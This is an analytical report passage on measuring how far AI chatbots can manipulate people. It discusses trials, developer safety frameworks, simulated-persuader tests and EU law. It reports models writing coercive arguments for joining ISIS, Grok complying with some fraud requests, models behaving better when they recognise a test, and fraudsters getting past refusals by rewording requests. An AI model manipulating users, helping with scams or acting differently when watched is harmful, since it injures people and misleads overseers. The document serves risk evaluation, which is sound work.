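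Wardle and colleagues read the conversations from an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot, DebunkBot, argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. They found that resistance played a central part among those most committed to a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A small average effect could hide people like this, some of whom might come away more convinced than before.

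But reading conversations can't establish what caused a change of mind. Someone who argues fiercely and then lowers her rating of a conspiracy theory might have lowered it anyway. Only a comparison with similar people who had a different conversation can show whether the conversation made the difference. Random assignment provides that comparison and also balances the groups' beliefs about AI. It works even when every conversation is different, because it measures the effect of talking to that chatbot, whatever the chatbot writes. Wardle and colleagues accept that trials provide this evidence about cause, and want other methods used alongside them.

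Their criticism is strongest against short trials with strangers, but researchers can run many other kinds of randomised experiment. The Chinese lender randomly assigned nearly 150,000 real debts during its normal business. Researchers could also find people who had refused a request, ask them to talk to a chatbot about it, and then randomly choose half to discuss it with a friend before giving their final answer. If far fewer of that half agreed than of the others, experiments on people who decide alone would be overestimating how often AI overcomes a refusal in ordinary life.

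## Using the evidence to rate manipulation risk

Developers and regulators have to make decisions long before anyone runs the ideal experiment, so they have to use results about £1 bonuses and policy opinions to judge risks to people's savings, health or votes. That judgement depends on much more than how persuasive the model is, because the same chatbot can be a serious risk in one setting and a minor one in another.

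### From an effect to a rating

A borrower might ask an assistant for a cheap loan and end up with an expensive one. To rate that risk, a regulator has to name an actor and a target. In this case, the actor is a lender that runs its own assistant, and the targets are applicants who would choose the cheap loan if they saw both. "AI manipulates people" is too vague to rate, because a lender, a fraudster and a political campaign have different kinds of power over different people. The regulator should measure an outcome as close as possible to the harm, so it should count expensive loans rather than measure how people feel about the lender.

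Suppose 50,000 people a year use the assistant, half of them would prefer the cheap loan, and the expensive one costs £400 more. No experiment has measured how many of those 25,000 people an assistant could steer to the expensive loan. In the closest experiments, on imaginary purchases and e-books, the effect was roughly 30 people in 100, but people who could lose £400 may be far more careful. If the true figure is 3 in 100, 750 people lose a total of £300,000 a year, rising to 7,500 people and £3 million if it is 30 in 100.

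A tenfold range may still be enough for a decision. If the regulator would act on a loss of £200,000, both ends of the range are above her threshold and more research wouldn't change her mind. If she would act only on a loss above £1 million, more research could change her mind, and she knows which number to measure. She should set the threshold before she sees the results, for the same reason that researchers should decide in advance who counts as unwilling.

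Safeguards lower the rating only as far as they change what people do. "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference in the book experiment, so she shouldn't assume a label on the loan would help. She also can't rely on the model to refuse, because "recommend our premium loan" is an ordinary instruction. Showing the cheapest loan next to the recommended one might do more, and the lender could test that by showing both to a random half of applicants.

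When the user is a fraudster, the model's refusals matter more, but a high refusal rate can be misleading. If a model refuses 90% of requests to help with a scam, and each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, a fraudster who tries 20 wordings has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower. Even so, a developer that notices repeated attempts and closes the account may prevent more harm than one that only raises its refusal rate to 95%.

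### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its rules for managing severe risks from its models. Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

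An alert level below the threshold gives an early warning. If a model stays under the alert level, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of testing will stay under the threshold.

The company tested Gemini 3 Pro in a study with 610 people in the UK, which Akbulut and colleagues later expanded into their nine experiments. When told to manipulate, the model changed beliefs and behaviour more than the information cards did on most measures. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found no significant difference between this model and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the results were not near the alert level. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a largest odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and placed the newer model below the alert level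 too.

The model card doesn't give the rate among people who read the cards, so we can't convert the 3.6 into a number of people. It also doesn't specify whether the 3.6 comes from people who started out opposed and switched sides or from people who became surer of a view they already leaned towards.

Neither document states in its text what odds ratio would trigger the alert, so outsiders can't tell how close 3.6 is to that threshold. Publishing the threshold in advance would take little effort and would let readers check the company's conclusion for themselves.

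The finding of no significant difference between the two models is also limited by the sample size. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, with half of them starting on the opposite side and about half of those switching, the 95% interval around the difference between the models would extend nearly 10 percentage points either way. Gemini 3 Pro could have been several points better at converting opponents without the study detecting it. Comparing each model with the cards gives some protection against missing a slow build-up of such gains, because the cards don't improve from one model to the next.

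A bigger gap is that the study's participants had one conversation and could give up a few pounds at most, while the threshold concerns severe harm in high-stakes settings. Someone has to judge how large an effect on small choices would be worrying, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its risk assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

If a model reaches the threshold, the company can still release it once safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. These may include extra safety training, monitoring, checks on who the users are, and action against accounts. The company also considers how widely it will release the model, how often people have misused similar models, and what other public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every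 developer uses it, each can cite the others' models to justify its own release, and the combined risk may keep growing.

The 2026 version added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. Yet the lender in the example, who costs thousands of people £400 each, would probably cause harm in that range.

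These results are also no longer the latest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, including tests by independent evaluators. Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the release, that the summary of the new model's safety assessment cannot rule out that it has reached various thresholds. Those may not include manipulation, but the uncertainty is a reason not to assume that February's rating still applies.

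### What other developers measure

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks, but the company removed persuasion in April 2025. It planned to address persuasion through its rules on how models should behave, limits on their use in political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may do more to prevent harm than a threshold would, but they don't require the company to find out how persuasive a new model is before releasing it.

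Anthropic's experiment with fifty data analysts tested its agent on people and is useful evidence about professionals who rely on an AI at work. But the agent was instructed not to mislead, so the result can't show what a dishonest agent would achieve.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, used no human targets in the test it reported for Grok 4.20. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company used MakeMeSay, a game developed by OpenAI. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a smaller Grok model, down from 13% for Grok 4. Because the game is a particularly simple test of manipulation, xAI concluded that its model's persuasive abilities don't pose a significant risk.

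The conclusion doesn't follow, because a persuader who fails at this easy game could still succeed at a harder kind of manipulation that needs a different skill. Getting someone to say "volcano" without mentioning volcanoes takes indirect hints, while the chatbots that changed opinions did it mostly by making many factual claims. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* also found that results from different manipulation tests barely correlate.

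The target in the game isn't unwilling either, because it has no view to defend and loses nothing by saying the word. So a model that always won the game might still be unable to get a reluctant person to hand over £5.

Two other results in the same document may matter more for fraud, because criminals don't need an exceptionally persuasive model if an ordinary one will write to thousands of people for them. In a test of explicitly malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment, Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the requests. In the audit's scenarios where its standing instructions encouraged it to cooperate with misuse, it did so 32% of the time, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1.

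### When the target is also a model

In a typical simulated test, researchers give one model a goal, such as getting a donation, and a second model a character to play, such as a retired teacher who distrusts charities. The two models exchange messages for a fixed number of turns. A third model then judges from the transcript whether the persuader used manipulative tactics, or whether the teacher gave in.

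These tests cost little to run, and a developer can repeat them identically for every new model. They can also cover requests that no ethics committee would allow with people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduced a test of whether models will try to persuade someone into harmful beliefs or crimes. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote empathetic and coercive arguments when asked to persuade a user to join ISIS.

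*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* gives August 2025 results for four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All four attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, and less often on clearly harmful topics. In the later tests, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had become worse. The test measures what the persuader will write, so a simulated target works well even if it doesn't react like a person.

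| Test | Target | What it counts | What it can tell us about refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, efficacy | 610 people | Changes in beliefs, donations, petition signatures | Something about opponents, little about refusers |
| Google DeepMind, propensity | Simulated users and real conversations | Manipulative cues in the model's replies | How a model may treat them |
| xAI, MakeMeSay | Another model | Saying a codeword | Almost nothing |
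| FAR.AI | Simulated users | Attempts to persuade on harmful topics | Whether a model will try |

It is much harder to learn from a simulated target whether persuasion would succeed. A model playing the retired teacher has no money to lose, doesn't get tired and won't regret a gift. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, which may make them give in too easily. If the instructions tell the model to hold firm, it may never give in, and the result then depends mostly on how the instructions were worded.

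The persuader also behaves differently with a simulated target. In the simulations by Akbulut and colleagues, the rate of manipulative cues was roughly double the rate in conversations with real people. Perhaps the simulated participants kept arguing where a person would have changed the subject, which would give the model more occasions to try guilt or fear. If a developer had set its warning threshold at, for example, cues in half of all replies, the simulated conversations would have triggered a warning but the real ones would not.

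Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. About 9% of the time in xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 said that it might be in a test, and xAI notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Zvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models. A simulated user who sounds slightly artificial is an obvious clue, so simulated tests could underestimate manipulation, even though Akbulut and colleagues' simulations produced more of it.

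The policy game by Moore and colleagues gives a rare direct comparison between simulated and human targets. The persuaders first played against a computer target programmed to draw only rational conclusions, then against people. When the persuader couldn't see what the target valued, o3 did worse than chance against the programmed target but at least as well as human persuaders against human targets. A developer that had tested o3 only on the programmed target would have badly underrated its ability to persuade people. That target followed fixed rules, though, and a language model playing a person might be more realistic.

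Simulated targets can match the average rate at which humans give in and still rank persuaders wrongly. Suppose persuader A converts 10% of human refusers and 5% of simulated ones, while persuader B converts 5% of humans and 10% of simulated ones. Both groups of targets give in 7.5% of the time on average, but a developer using the simulation would choose A as the safer model, even though A converts twice as many humans as B. To check a simulation properly, researchers need to try several persuaders on both kinds of target and see whether the rankings agree, ideally with targets who have refused the same request for the same reasons.

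### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulative uses of AI. Broadly, a use is illegal if all of these conditions are met: the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques; these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made; and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. A separate rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

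The law doesn't require a refusal, so it can protect the borrower who never objected. But the decision must be one he would not otherwise have made, which is very close to what net conversion measures.

The definitions in El-Sayed and colleagues' framework can give a different result from the law. The chatbot that invented a sponsor to get 50p manipulated its target, but losing 50p isn't significant harm. A chatbot that used the same lie to get someone's rent money might well break the law.

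This creates a problem for experiments, because researchers keep losses small for ethical reasons. An experiment in which people lose at most £3 cannot show significant harm, however well the manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues argue that low-level harm to individuals may add up to serious harm to society, so small effects can still be worth measuring.

The words "reasonably likely" mean that a regulator doesn't have to wait for the harm. She could use transcripts to show that the lender's assistant deceives people, a randomised comparison to show that it changes their decisions, and the lender's own accounts to show what those decisions cost. None of these would prove the case alone. The randomised comparison would be easier to defend if it used the lender's real customers, because the lender could argue that paid survey participants choose loans more carelessly.

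Makers of the most capable general-purpose models face different rules, and many have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory therefore has to consider manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out. But the code mainly covers manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model could pass such an assessment and still help a swindler cheat a few hundred lonely people, whose best protection would be the law against fraud.

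### Precaution or restraint

People who favour precaution can point to the experiments on opinions, in which an AI changed the minds of many people who opposed a policy and participants rarely noticed when its claims were false. Models also keep improving, while the studies that measure them take months or years. If society waits for researchers to measure serious harm, many people will already have suffered it.

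The argument for a restrained risk rating is that a change of opinion may not lead people to do something that demands a sacrifice. Simon compares the average effect in the *Levers* experiments, about 10 points out of 100, to going from mild opposition to beer to feeling lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine. He also reports that a conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, so a written message would have moved people by about seven points and the conversation added only about three. Most people never start such a conversation with a persuader, and the petition results suggest that opponents who change their minds a little mostly don't act on it.

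Both sides are right about the evidence they choose. They disagree largely about what to assume where there is no evidence, and there is none on people who firmly refuse and have something to lose. Large effects on lightly held opinions don't show that an AI can talk a saver out of £20,000, and the difficulty of getting people's attention offers little protection to someone who already talks to the same assistant every evening.

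How much evidence we need also depends on what a safeguard costs. Suppose a safeguard would prevent £1 million of harm if the danger is real. If it costs £50,000, it is worth having if we think there is more than a 5% chance that the danger is real. If it costs £600,000, that chance must be above 60%. On current evidence, it seems reasonable to require companies to keep records of what their assistants recommend, to test new models on people as well as on other models, and to watch for accounts that run scams. Withholding a generally useful model only because it argues well would need much stronger evidence. Google DeepMind reasons similarly when it recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold, because it thinks this kind of harm develops relatively slowly and society has other defences against it.

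To justify the more expensive safeguards, supporters of precaution would need to show that a current model gets people to agree to a specific request they had refused, and that it does so at a clearly higher rate than in a control group. The request would have to be one where agreeing means a loss that would hurt them. Even an effect of 3 percentage points would be serious for an assistant with millions of users. Evidence from ordinary life could also be enough, for example if a bank randomly gave some customers a new assistant and those customers bought more products that they later tried to cancel.

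Supporters of restraint would need to show that the effect on refusers stays close to zero as the stakes rise, with an estimate precise enough to rule out an effect that matters. They would need to show this for assistants that people have used for months, because their argument about attention is weakest there. The companies that run those assistants could do this research soonest, but they also have the most to lose from the answer, so outside researchers should be able to check the data.
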